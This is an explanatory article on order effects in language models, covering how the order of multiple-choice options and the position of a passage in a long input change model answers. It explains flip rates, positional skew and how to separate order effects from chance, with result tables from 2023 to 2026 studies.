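# Order effects in language models: option order in multiple choice and position in long inputs

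## What is an order effect, and what would a model without one do?

An order effect is a change in a language model's answer caused only by rearranging material whose order should not matter. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and continue it. They have shown order effects when choosing from a list of options and when answering from a long input in which a single passage holds the answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured both effects in models as recent as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.

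Users mostly encounter order effects when they suspect that an answer depended on where something appeared in the prompt. Suppose a user asks an assistant which of four health plans suits a family of five. The assistant recommends the first plan listed, and the user objects, "you picked the first option because it was first." Another user pastes in a sixty-page lease and asks whether the tenant may leave early. The assistant says no, although a clause on page thirty-one allows it, and the user replies, "you ignored the clause in the middle of my contract."

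Both complaints are claims about a cause, and we can't tell from the answer alone whether either is right. The first plan may be the best one, since the best of four options will be listed first a quarter of the time if the order is random. And the model might have misread the clause even if it had been on page one.

### From text to answer

A model reads text as tokens, short words or pieces of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. According to *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), developers used to train models with windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens. By 2023, some windows had reached 100,000. The lease, at perhaps 40,000 tokens, fits easily into a window of that size, so the size of the window is usually a poor explanation for a missed clause.

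The model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Above zero, the software draws a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, and at zero it takes the most probable token, at least in theory.

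Order enters this process through attention, the step in which the model combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model computes a weighted sum over the tokens it can draw on, with larger weights for the more relevant ones. A sum is the same whatever the order of its terms, so with this step alone the model could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) identifies the two sources of order as the positional encoding, a set of numbers that mark each token's position, and the attention mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Because of the mask, the model processes the fourth health plan with the other three in view, but the first plan with none of the others. If the user's question comes at the end, the model also processes the clause on page thirty-one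 before it reaches the question.

How much the model writes before it answers also matters. A single-pass answer comes from the first output token, with no written reasoning before it. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), for instance, takes whichever option letter has the highest probability as the next token. If A has a probability of 0.41 and B has 0.38, the answer is A, but a small change in the probabilities could make it B. With chain of thought, the model writes out reasoning first; Li and colleagues prompted this by adding "Let's think step by step". Developers train a thinking model to produce long reasoning before it answers. In both cases the reasoning becomes part of the text the model continues from, so the final choice depends on that reasoning as well as the original list.

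Many assistants also have a search step. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system looks through a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the model's input along with the question. Liu and colleagues imitated this with passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one of them, the answer document, contained the answer, and the others were distractors. This matters for the lease, because some products search a long upload and pass on only parts of it. If the search step never delivered page thirty-one, the model had no clause to ignore, and the fault lies with the search. (Researchers also use "retrieval" for a model's ability to find and repeat something already in its input, which is a different thing.)

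### Permutation invariance

The property that a model without order effects would have is called permutation invariance. Take a question $q$ and segments $s_1$ to $s_K$, which could be options or documents, and write $f$ for the model's answer. Then

$$f(q, s_{\pi(1)}, \dots, s_{\pi(K)}) = f(q, s_1, \dots, s_K) \quad \text{for every ordering } \pi.$$

A model without an order effect gives the same answer however the segments are arranged. If the software samples tokens at random, each answer must instead have the same probability in every arrangement, since two samples can differ even when the order is the same.

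"The same answer" here means the same content. Each option has a label, the letter or number attached to it, and a position, its place in the list. A model that replies "A" under every ordering recommends a different health plan each time the list rotates, and Ok and colleagues rightly count that as a change.

Four options have 24 orderings and twenty documents have about 2.4 billion billion, so nobody checks the equation for every ordering of a long input. Li and colleagues use a weaker condition, that the model's average score over a whole set of questions should stay about the same from one ordering to another. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but a model can meet it while changing its answers to many individual questions. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tested a commercial model that writes no text and returns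 a probability for each option in one pass. They gave it 1,987 four-option questions on computer security, each in four orderings that moved every option through every position. Accuracy varied by only 0.8 percentage points across the orderings, yet 37.4% of the questions did not get the same answer in all four, so the gains and losses had nearly cancelled out.

Strict invariance is possible. McIlroy-Young and colleagues changed the positional encoding and the attention mask so that the model receives the options as an unordered set, and they proved that its output then cannot depend on the order of the options. They were motivated partly by cases like that of a doctor who relies on a model's summary of several medical papers. If shuffling the papers changes the summary, it is hard to see why the doctor should trust any version of it.

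Invariance means only that the choice stays the same when the order changes, though. A program that always chose the longest option would satisfy the equation but be useless for picking a health plan.

### Where order carries meaning

This does not apply where the order itself carries information, as it often does in language. In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) count sets, table rows and answer options among the inputs whose order should make no difference. They also encounter an exception, because an option that reads "None of the above" stops making sense at the top of the list.

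Such options can create the appearance of an order effect where there is none. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, sampled 1,140 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, and found 78 with an option of the "all of the above" type. That option was correct in 41 of them, and in 37 of those 41 it was option D. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate each option separately, so the order of the options could not affect its ratings. It still scored only 77.4% on questions whose answer was D, but 82.6% when they excluded the "all of the above" cases, so the low score at D came from the kind of option that tends to be placed there.

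The clearest example of meaningful order is a chronology, where swapping two events changes what the text says happened. Order also carries meaning in search results ranked best first, so a model that favours the top results is using information about their relevance. Liu and colleagues worried about this because their distractors were in order of decreasing relevance. They shuffled the distractors, told the models that the order was random, and found the same trends, so an assumed ranking does not explain their results.

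In both running examples, order can carry information. If the user says the health plans are listed from favourite to least favourite, being first is a fair reason to prefer a plan. Most clauses in a lease mean the same on page five as on page thirty-one, but a clause containing "subject to the preceding section" depends on the section before it, and an amendment overrides what came earlier. Moving such a clause changes the contract, so a different answer may then be correct.

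### Three things that look like an order effect

Chance variation is the easiest thing to mistake for an order effect. The same prompt can produce different answers, by design when the temperature is above zero, but also when it is zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains the temperature-zero case by starting with rounding. On a computer, 0.1 plus $10^{20}$ minus $10^{20}$ gives either 0 or 0.1, depending on which step comes first. A server groups its additions differently depending on how many requests it is handling together, so other people's requests can slightly change the probabilities behind your answer.

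Nudges like these rarely matter when the model is close to certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible effects for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant ones between 0.2 and 0.8. Ok and colleagues found that the answers that change with option order also cluster on questions where the two leading options have similar probabilities. A user who reshuffles the four health plans once and gets a different recommendation therefore can't yet tell whether the new order or one of these nudges caused it.

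When Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares asked each computer-security question four times in the same form, 9.2% of the questions got differing answers, compared with 37.4% under four orderings. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reports a wider gap for small models on a test of social stereotypes. Repeating the run with the test items reshuffled changed at most 4.2% of choices, while swapping the order of the options changed 38 to 73% of answers. Chance does change some answers in these tests (one small model called the low-income parents attentive in one run and the affluent parents in two others, with the options in the same order throughout), but too few to account for the effect of order.

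In the lease example, the main risk is mistaking an effect of input length for an order effect. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, padded short problems with irrelevant text. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, still reproduced the problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. In one example, the padding was only spaces, 25,000 of them. The model correctly restated that x1 is 100 and that x2 equals x1, worked out that x2 is 100, and then wrote that it did not have the value of x2.

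Accuracy fell by a similar amount when they put the relevant text directly before the question, which is about the most favourable position. So the assistant might have got the lease wrong because of its length, wherever the clause stood. Separating the effect of position from the effect of length requires changing one at a time. Liu and colleagues moved the answer document while keeping the number of documents fixed, and separately added or removed distractors.

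A model can also make errors that don't depend on order. Liu and colleagues also gave each model only the document containing the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, answered 88.3% of the questions correctly. The document's position among others can't explain the nearly 12% it got wrong, because there were no other documents. Ok and colleagues call a multiple-choice question "stable-wrong" if the model picks the same incorrect option under every ordering they test. Similarly, if the assistant recommends the same unsuitable health plan wherever it appears in the list, the recommendation is wrong but isn't an order effect.

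### An answer can depend on order and still be right

An answer can depend on the order of the options and still be correct, though people who say "you picked it because it was first" usually mean that the pick was also bad. McIlroy-Young and colleagues show a question that Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, answers correctly with the options in their original order and incorrectly with the order reversed. Someone who saw only the original order would have had no reason to complain, even though the answer depended on that order.

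This is common. The percentages that Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares give for their computer-security questions multiply out as follows:

| Answer in the original order | Same answer in all four orderings | Answer changes between orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 49.3% | 14.0% |
| Wrong | 13.3% | 23.4% |

The repeated calls showed that some of the right-hand column is due to chance. Even so, the model was right in the original order on more than a third of the questions where its answer changed, and wrong on about a fifth of those where its answer stayed the same.

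The error rate is about three times as high in the table's right-hand column, but Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares warn against concluding that instability causes mistakes. There is one way to be consistently right and there are several ways to be wrong, so some association between instability and error would appear by arithmetic alone. They simulated a model with the same accuracy and consistency but no preference for any position, and its error rate was more than five times as high on the unstable questions. So the family with the four health plans may be right that the order decided the recommendation, and the recommended plan may still be the best one.

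## How is sensitivity to order measured, and how much of it could be chance?

Researchers need one number for how often a model's answers change when the options are reordered, and another for which positions the changing answers favour. A model can change its answers often without favouring any position in the list. Many published scores mix the two measures.

### Counting the answers that change

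The usual test is a cyclic rotation of the options. For example, four health plans appear in the orders 1234, 4123, 3412 and 2341, so that each plan takes each position once. The flip rate is the share of questions for which the content of the model's answer, rather than just its position, differs between any of these orders.

Ok and colleagues give an example of a flip on a school question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small open model, answered A under all four rotations, so it chose heat, then electrical, then solar, then light. In the three orderings it got wrong, heat still had between 32% and 44% of the probability, and the option at A had the rest.

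A flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing which orderings were tested. Where Ok and colleagues ran all 24 orders of four options, the average flip rate was 47%, compared with 38% for the four rotations alone. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) reports a "pairwise flip rate", the fraction of pairs of orderings that disagree, which is lower. If a model picks plan 1 in one of four rotations and plan 4 in the other three, the question counts as a full flip in the ordinary rate, but only three of the six pairs disagree. *Maya a1* (2026) rotates lists of up to five options but uses six random orderings for lists of twelve, so its flip rates for short and long lists don't measure quite the same thing.

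Accuracy also limits how many questions can flip. Each question has one correct option, so a model that changes its choice must be wrong in at least one ordering. Take $N$ questions with $K$ options each, and let $A$ be the accuracy averaged over all rotations. The model gives $NK(1-A)$ wrong answers in total, and every flipping question uses up at least one of them. The flip rate $FL$ therefore obeys

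$$FL \le \min(1,\; K(1-A)).$$

At 95% accuracy on four-option questions, at most 20% of the questions can flip. At 99% accuracy, the limit is 4%, and at 75% or below, there is no limit. High accuracy on an easy benchmark therefore partly guarantees a low flip rate, which is little evidence of how the model would handle harder questions. This may be why Tamba's tests of four commercial models, described in *Bits or permutations?* (2026), could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95%.

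The cap doesn't explain everything, though. Ok and colleagues found that more accurate models still flipped less in four-option results with accuracy of 75% or less, where the cap doesn't apply (a rank correlation of -0.88).

### One score made of two

Now pool all the answers a model gives, over every question and every rotation, and let $f(r)$ be the share that falls on position $r$. A model without an order effect puts a quarter of its answers on each of four positions. The pooled standard deviation of selection rates, or pooled SD, measures the departure from that:

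$$\text{std}(f) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_r \left(f(r) - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2}.$$

Ok and colleagues proved that this score is exactly the product of two others, and the proof is short. Start with a stable question, one where the model sticks to the same plan throughout. That plan visits each position once, so the answers land once on each position and contribute an even share. Any unevenness must come from the flipping questions. Write $g(r)$ for the share of *their* answers that falls on position $r$. The pooled share is then a weighted average of the two groups:

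$$f(r) = (1 - FL)\cdot\frac{1}{K} + FL \cdot g(r).$$

Subtracting $1/K$ from both sides gives

$$f(r) - \frac{1}{K} = FL\left(g(r) - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

At every position, the departure from an even share is the flipping questions' departure multiplied by the flip rate. A standard deviation scales the same way, so

$$\text{std}(f) = FL \times \text{std}(g).$$

The last factor, $\text{std}(g)$, is the positional skew. With four options, it ranges from 0, when the flipping answers are spread evenly across positions, to about 0.433, when they are all in one position.

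Here is a small case with four questions and four rotations:

| Question | Letters chosen | Options chosen | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | C, D, A, B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A, A, A, A | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A, A, B, C | 1, 4, 4, 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | | | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Questions 3 and 4 flip, so the flip rate is 0.5. Their eight answers are split 6, 1, 1 and 0 across the four positions. As shares, these are 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 and 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.293. All sixteen answers are split 8, 3, 3 and 2, and the standard deviation of their shares is about 0.147, which equals the flip rate times 0.293.

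Because the pooled SD is the product of the flip rate and the skew, very different models can have the same value. Suppose one model flips on 60% of questions with a skew of 0.05, and another flips on 10% with a skew of 0.30. Both have a pooled SD of 0.03, and if A is the favoured letter and the others share the rest equally, both choose A for about 30% of all answers. With the first model, the family with the health plans has good reason to think the order could have changed the recommendation, but little reason to blame the first position, since the model chooses A only about 34% of the time on the questions where it flips. With the second, the order usually makes no difference, but on the questions where it does, the model chooses A about 77% of the time.

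The same thing happens with real models. Ok and colleagues found nearly equal pooled SDs for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on a test of everyday physical reasoning and for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on a logic test, even though they came from opposite combinations of the two factors. A flip rate reported alone can leave out just as much. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) describes replications of political science studies in which a model chose between paired items and saw each pair in both orders. The flip rates in two of the studies were 8.8% and 8.5%, but the model leaned towards the second item in one and had almost no lean in the other.

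The identity requires that each option appear equally often in each position. If a test used only the original order and its reverse, a model that always chose plan 1 would answer A half the time and D half the time. Its answers would look skewed toward those positions even though it never changed its choice. With random sets of four orderings, Ok and colleagues found that the pooled SD typically differed from the product by about a sixth. Their correction for such cases needs only the list of orderings and the choices.

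### Scores that need an answer key

None of the measures so far depends on which option is correct, so they work for questions with no official answer, like the family's. Benchmark studies, however, mostly report how order affects accuracy.

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced RStd, the most common score of this kind. RStd is the standard deviation of recall across the answer labels, where recall for A is the share of questions the model gets right among those whose correct answer is A. Zheng and colleagues preferred it to counting how often the model picks each letter because a benchmark's correct answers may be spread unevenly across the labels. If A is correct for 40% of the questions, a perfect model chooses A 40% of the time, and a simple count would make it look biased.

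RStd has a related weakness when it is calculated from a single ordering. The questions with their answer at D are then different from those with their answer at A, and they may be harder, for example because "all of the above" options tend to appear at D. Hanna and Feng avoid this by pooling all the rotations, so that each question counts once with its answer at each position.

The placement range is a simpler measure. Researchers move the correct option to A in every question and record the accuracy, do the same for B, C and D, and subtract the lowest accuracy from the highest. Li and colleagues apply it to documents as well as options, by moving the document that contains the answer through a long input.

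Suppose that in the example above the model answers question 1 correctly and question 2 incorrectly, and that option 4 is the correct answer to question 4. The model answers question 3 correctly only when the correct option is at A. Accuracy is then 75% when the correct options are at A, 50% at B, 50% at C and 25% at D, so RStd is 17.7 percentage points and the placement range is 50. If the correct answer to question 4 were instead option 2, which the model never chooses, the placement range would fall to 25 points, but the flip rate and the skew would not change.

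Stable questions are right at every position or wrong at every position, so they don't contribute to either score. The placement range therefore can't exceed the flip rate. It can be far smaller, so average accuracy can stay level while many individual answers change. For example, if 1,000 questions are asked in two orders, and 80 answers go from right to wrong, 75 go from wrong to right and 60 move from one wrong option to another, then 21.5% of the answers change but accuracy falls by only half a point.

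Hanna and Feng observed almost exactly this in Claude Haiku 4.5, which flipped on 22.5% of their MMLU questions with an RStd of only 0.42 points. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, its RStd fell from 5.56 to 0.81, which alone would suggest the problem was nearly solved, but its flip rate hardly moved (54.7% to 53.3%).

The same caution applies to studies that compare accuracy before and after a shuffle. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, concludes that shuffling the answer choices has no meaningful effect on performance in a law-school admission test. This conclusion about scores rests on McNemar's test, which compares only the number of answers that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right. If the two numbers are equal, the test detects no effect, however many answers changed.

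### Chance in the flip rate

A flip rate should be compared with how often answers change when an identical prompt is repeated, using the same number of calls in both cases. Ok and colleagues put the same MMLU questions to gpt-6-luna, a commercial model, under four rotations of the options, and its answer flipped on 34.2% of the questions. When they repeated one ordering, the two answers differed on 16.8%. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because four calls have more chances to disagree than two. Two calls with different orderings differed on 21.0% of the questions, so reordering added only about four percentage points to the rate for repeated prompts. For gpt-6.1-sol, the two answers differed on 1.7% of the questions when the ordering was repeated and 1.6% when it changed, so order had no visible effect.

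Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, 2026) made a similar comparison with ten models. Each model rated 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-step scale, at a temperature of 0.7. They repeated the prompt unchanged, and separately reversed the numbering so that 1 meant very positive instead of very negative. GPT-5.4 changed 5% of its ratings when the prompt was repeated and 10% when the numbering was reversed.

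They then applied McNemar's test more suitably, to the flips themselves. This test ignores ratings that changed under both reversal and repetition, or under neither. If the ratings that changed only on reversal clearly outnumber those that changed only on repetition, order had an effect that chance doesn't explain. Six of the ten models showed such an effect. The other four may also have been sensitive to order, because their noise was large enough to hide an effect of the size seen elsewhere.

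Wang and colleagues also claim that every model showed position bias at temperature zero, because every confidence interval for a flip rate excluded zero. I don't think this is strong evidence, since the type of interval they used excludes zero if even one answer changes, and hosted models can change an answer at temperature zero for reasons unrelated to order.

### Chance in the placement range

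The placement range is the best result minus the worst, so it is never negative, and some gap will appear by chance even if position has no systematic effect. To interpret the range, we need to know how large a gap to expect from chance alone.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between noise from a model giving different answers to the same question and noise from which questions were sampled. Wang recommends comparing two models on the same questions, because differences in question difficulty then largely cancel. The same method works for comparing one model's results at two positions.

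Li and colleagues placed the answer document at five positions in each of 500 questions. Assume that no position is better than another, but that between any two positions 10% of the answers differ in whether they are right, with gains and losses equally likely. The difference in accuracy between two positions then has a variance of 0.10/500. If each position's accuracy varies independently around a common value, it accounts for half of that variance, and its standard deviation is

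$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.10}{2 \times 500}} = 0.01,$$

or one percentage point. The gap between the highest and lowest of five draws from a normal distribution averages 2.33 standard deviations, so chance alone gives a placement range of about 2.3 points. For four positions the multiplier is 2.06. The table applies the calculation to the three sizes of test that Li and colleagues ran:

| Test | Questions | Positions | Average range from chance | Range that chance exceeds one time in twenty |
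|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, per language | 500 | 5 | 2.3 points | 3.9 points |
| Multiple choice, per non-English language | 1,425 | 4 | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Multiple choice, English | about 14,000 | 4 | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |

The 10% is an assumption. The chance range grows with the square root of this percentage, so in the top row 5% would give 1.6 points and 20% would give 3.3. The calculation also treats the questions as independent, and the true range would be larger if several questions were about the same article. Using the same questions at every position makes the chance range much smaller. With a fresh set of 500 questions at each position and an accuracy of 60%, it would be about 5 points.

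For the six larger models that Li and colleagues tested on English documents, the placement ranges are between 2.1 and 2.8 points, about what chance would produce under these assumptions. But in the English multiple-choice test, even a range of one point is more than chance would usually produce. The range doesn't record which position did worst. A dip at the same position in several models would be harder to attribute to chance, although results from models that answer the same 500 questions aren't fully independent.

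Researchers who have the individual scores don't need to assume the 10%. They can randomly shuffle each question's scores among the positions, recompute the range, and repeat this a few thousand times to see how often chance produces a range at least as large as the one they observed. Even a range well within chance wouldn't settle the complaint about the lease, because the calculation above assumes a model whose answers switch between right and wrong on one question in ten when the document moves.

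## How often does the order of options change a model's answer?

In 2023, moving the correct answer to a different letter could change a model's benchmark score by 20 or 30 percentage points. The scores of the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 usually change much less. But reshuffling the options once can still change more than a quarter of some current models' answers when they answer without reasoning first.

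### The first measurements, in 2023

Zheng and colleagues took the questions in MMLU and moved every correct answer to A, then every one to B, to C and to D. The models answered in a single pass. These are their accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Vicuna-33B | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 |
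| Falcon-40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama-30B gained 15 points when the correct answers were at A and lost 12 when they were at D. Falcon-40B-Instruct scored 31 points higher with the correct answers at D than at A. No letter was best for every model, and Zheng and colleagues found no consistent preference even among models of one family trained on the same data.

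On 1,000 questions whose correct answers fell equally often on A, B, C and D, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo chose C most often (32.3%). So in 2023 it would have been fair to suspect that Llama-30B picked an option because it came first, but GPT-3.5-Turbo chose A slightly less than 25% of the time.

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) found that reordering the options can change a model's accuracy by tens of percentage points. On MMLU's abstract algebra questions, GPT-4 scored 57% with the options in their original order, 80% in the best order and 27% in the worst. For InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, the gap between the best and worst orders reached 74 points on a set of logic puzzles.

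Pezeshkpour and Hruschka got GPT-4's scores of 80% and 27% by choosing the best and worst order separately for each question, knowing the right answer, so the model would not get either score in ordinary use. A question counts towards the best score if any order gives the right answer, and towards the worst score only if every order does. The gap between the two scores is therefore the share of questions that the model gets right in some orders and wrong in others, which is closer to a flip rate than to a placement range.

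The gap also grows with the number of orders, even if order has no effect. A model that picks at random between the correct option and one other on every question would score about 50% in any given order. Over 24 orders, though, it would almost always be right at least once and wrong at least once on each question, so the gap would be close to 100 points.

Some of the changes in answers were harmless. For example, both models were sensitive to option order on a question that asks what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale. Its options include both "overpriced" and "expensive", which are close in meaning.

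### Moving the correct answer in current models

Li and colleagues repeated the moving test on eight newer models. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion. The models either answered directly or wrote out reasoning first, with or without five worked examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues also used 1,425 translated questions in each of Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, for which the models wrote out reasoning but saw no examples. None of these runs used the models' thinking modes.

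The table gives the placement ranges in percentage points. The first four columns of numbers are for English.

| Model | Direct | Direct, 5 examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, 5 examples | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
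| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and chain of thought both reduce the effect considerably. Their figures support this best when the two are combined. With chain of thought and no examples, the range for Qwen3 models falls steadily with size, from 5.1 to 2.7 points. When models answer directly, the range does not consistently fall with size. Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the range of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4, the largest model whose size is known, has a larger range than Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

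When there were no examples, reasoning reduced the range in six of the eight models, made no difference to GPT-5.2, and increased the range for DeepSeek-V3.2. Reasoning helped less when Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. The same instruction to think step by step lowered RStd only from 5.5 to 4.5 on MMLU and slightly raised it on a science test. Newer models may make better use of the reasoning they write.

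Worked examples can make a model much more sensitive to option order. With five examples and no reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answers moved from A to B. Li and colleagues suggest that examples can introduce their own bias, for instance if their correct answers are spread unevenly across the letters. They call the influence of examples on DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2 marginal, but this fits poorly with GPT-5.2's range of 8.1 points when the examples included reasoning, which was the largest of any model in that setting, including Qwen3-1.7B. By the calculation in the previous section, chance would rarely produce a range of even one point on a test of this size.

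GPT-5.2's range of 20.8 points in Chinese is even harder to reconcile with the idea that the strongest models no longer have this problem. It is about as large as the ranges of several models from 2023. Li and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 does worse outside English but don't explain this figure. A strong preference for certain letters in Chinese could produce it. A scoring fault could too, because Li and colleagues counted an answer as right only if its letter matched exactly, and the software may have failed to recognise the letter more often for some options than for others.

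The other languages don't follow a simple pattern either. Qwen3-32B has a range of 2.6 points in Chinese and 29.5 in Arabic, while Qwen3-235B has a smaller range in Arabic than in English. DeepSeek-V4 is the most consistent, with ranges between 1.6 and 3.4 points in the four languages, not far above what chance alone could produce with 1,425 questions. So a good result in English is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another language.

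Where the range is large, the first option usually benefits. Li and colleagues report that accuracy was generally highest with the correct answer in first position, so the user who complains about the first health plan at least has the direction right. (The first option was also always labelled A, so this test can't separate the effect of the place from that of the letter.)

Their most optimistic claim, that thinking models are "nearly immune" to order, rests mainly on an improvement in one of the two models they tested. Switching on thinking made DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy more even across the four positions. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was already almost even without thinking, which left little to improve, and its overall score went down with thinking on.

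### Thinking models on a law-school test

Ku asked eight thinking models 1,037 five-option questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled. As the previous section explained, Ku's test of the scores can't show how many individual answers changed. The counts behind that test are more useful, especially when compared with a separate experiment in which Ku asked each question five times without shuffling.

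That experiment gives a minimum for chance variation. GPT-5's five answers were not all the same on 7.2% of the questions. On each of those questions, at least four of the ten possible pairs of answers differ, because the smallest possible split is one answer against four. Two repeated calls therefore disagree on at least 0.4 × 7.2%, or 2.9%, of the questions on average. The last column of the table gives this minimum for every model.

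| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Changed between right and wrong after shuffling | Minimum disagreement between two repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
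| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 6.2% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 25.0% | 22.2% |

In the six larger models, shuffling the options changed few answers, about as many as repeating the questions without shuffling might have changed. I put more weight on this comparison than on Ku's argument that the changes must be random because gains and losses were about equal. A shuffle moves roughly as many correct options away from a favoured letter as towards it, so gains and losses would balance even in a model that strongly preferred A.

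The two small models are harder to judge because they got around 40% of the questions wrong, and the count of changes leaves out switches from one wrong option to another. Their true flip rate under shuffling must be higher than the table shows, and it could be well above the chance rate.

The large models had the opposite problem, since the test was so easy for them that few answers could change between right and wrong. GPT-5 averaged 98.75% over the two orders, so at most 2.5% of its answers could have changed in this way, and 0.5% did. This is encouraging, but we can't assume that GPT-5 would be as steady on harder questions.

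### One shuffle, one pass

Decision models return a probability for each option in a single pass, which suits software that needs a choice without an explanation, such as a system that sends customers' messages to the right department. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) tested ten models used this way. They asked each question with its options in the original order and again after one shuffle, and counted how many answers changed.

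In one of their benchmarks, the model has to choose which of 20 intents a message to a bank expresses, such as a complaint about a wrong exchange rate on a purchase abroad. In another, it has to choose which of 20 internet discussion groups a post came from. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options, and the other two benchmarks have between three and six. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

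| Model | Bank messages (20 options) | Newsgroups (20) | MMLU-Pro (10) | Typed Decisions (4–5) | JevBench (3–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Mercury Decide | 3.7 | 5.3 | 22.3 | 9.8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.9 | 6.7 | 27.7 | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 7.7 | 14.3 | 31.9 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0 | 18.7 | 44.4 | 12.2 | 21.6 |
| Kev 9B | 7.0 | 6.3 | 31.4 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
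| Tev1 4B | 6.3 | 9.0 | 32.9 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Intern-Decision 4B | 10.7 | 12.3 | 37.8 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Torchcast 12B | 11.7 | 14.0 | 34.7 | 13.5 | 4.3 |
| Laya | 29.3 | 27.7 | 54.9 | 26.7 | 14.4 |

The first three are commercial products, and the last five are open models whose developers trained them specifically to make decisions. That training didn't remove the effect. The developers of Torchcast and Kev had used the dataset that the bank messages come from, but a shuffle still changed 11.7% of Torchcast's answers on those messages and 7.0% of Kev's. Laya's 54.9% on MMLU-Pro means little, since its accuracy there was close to guessing.

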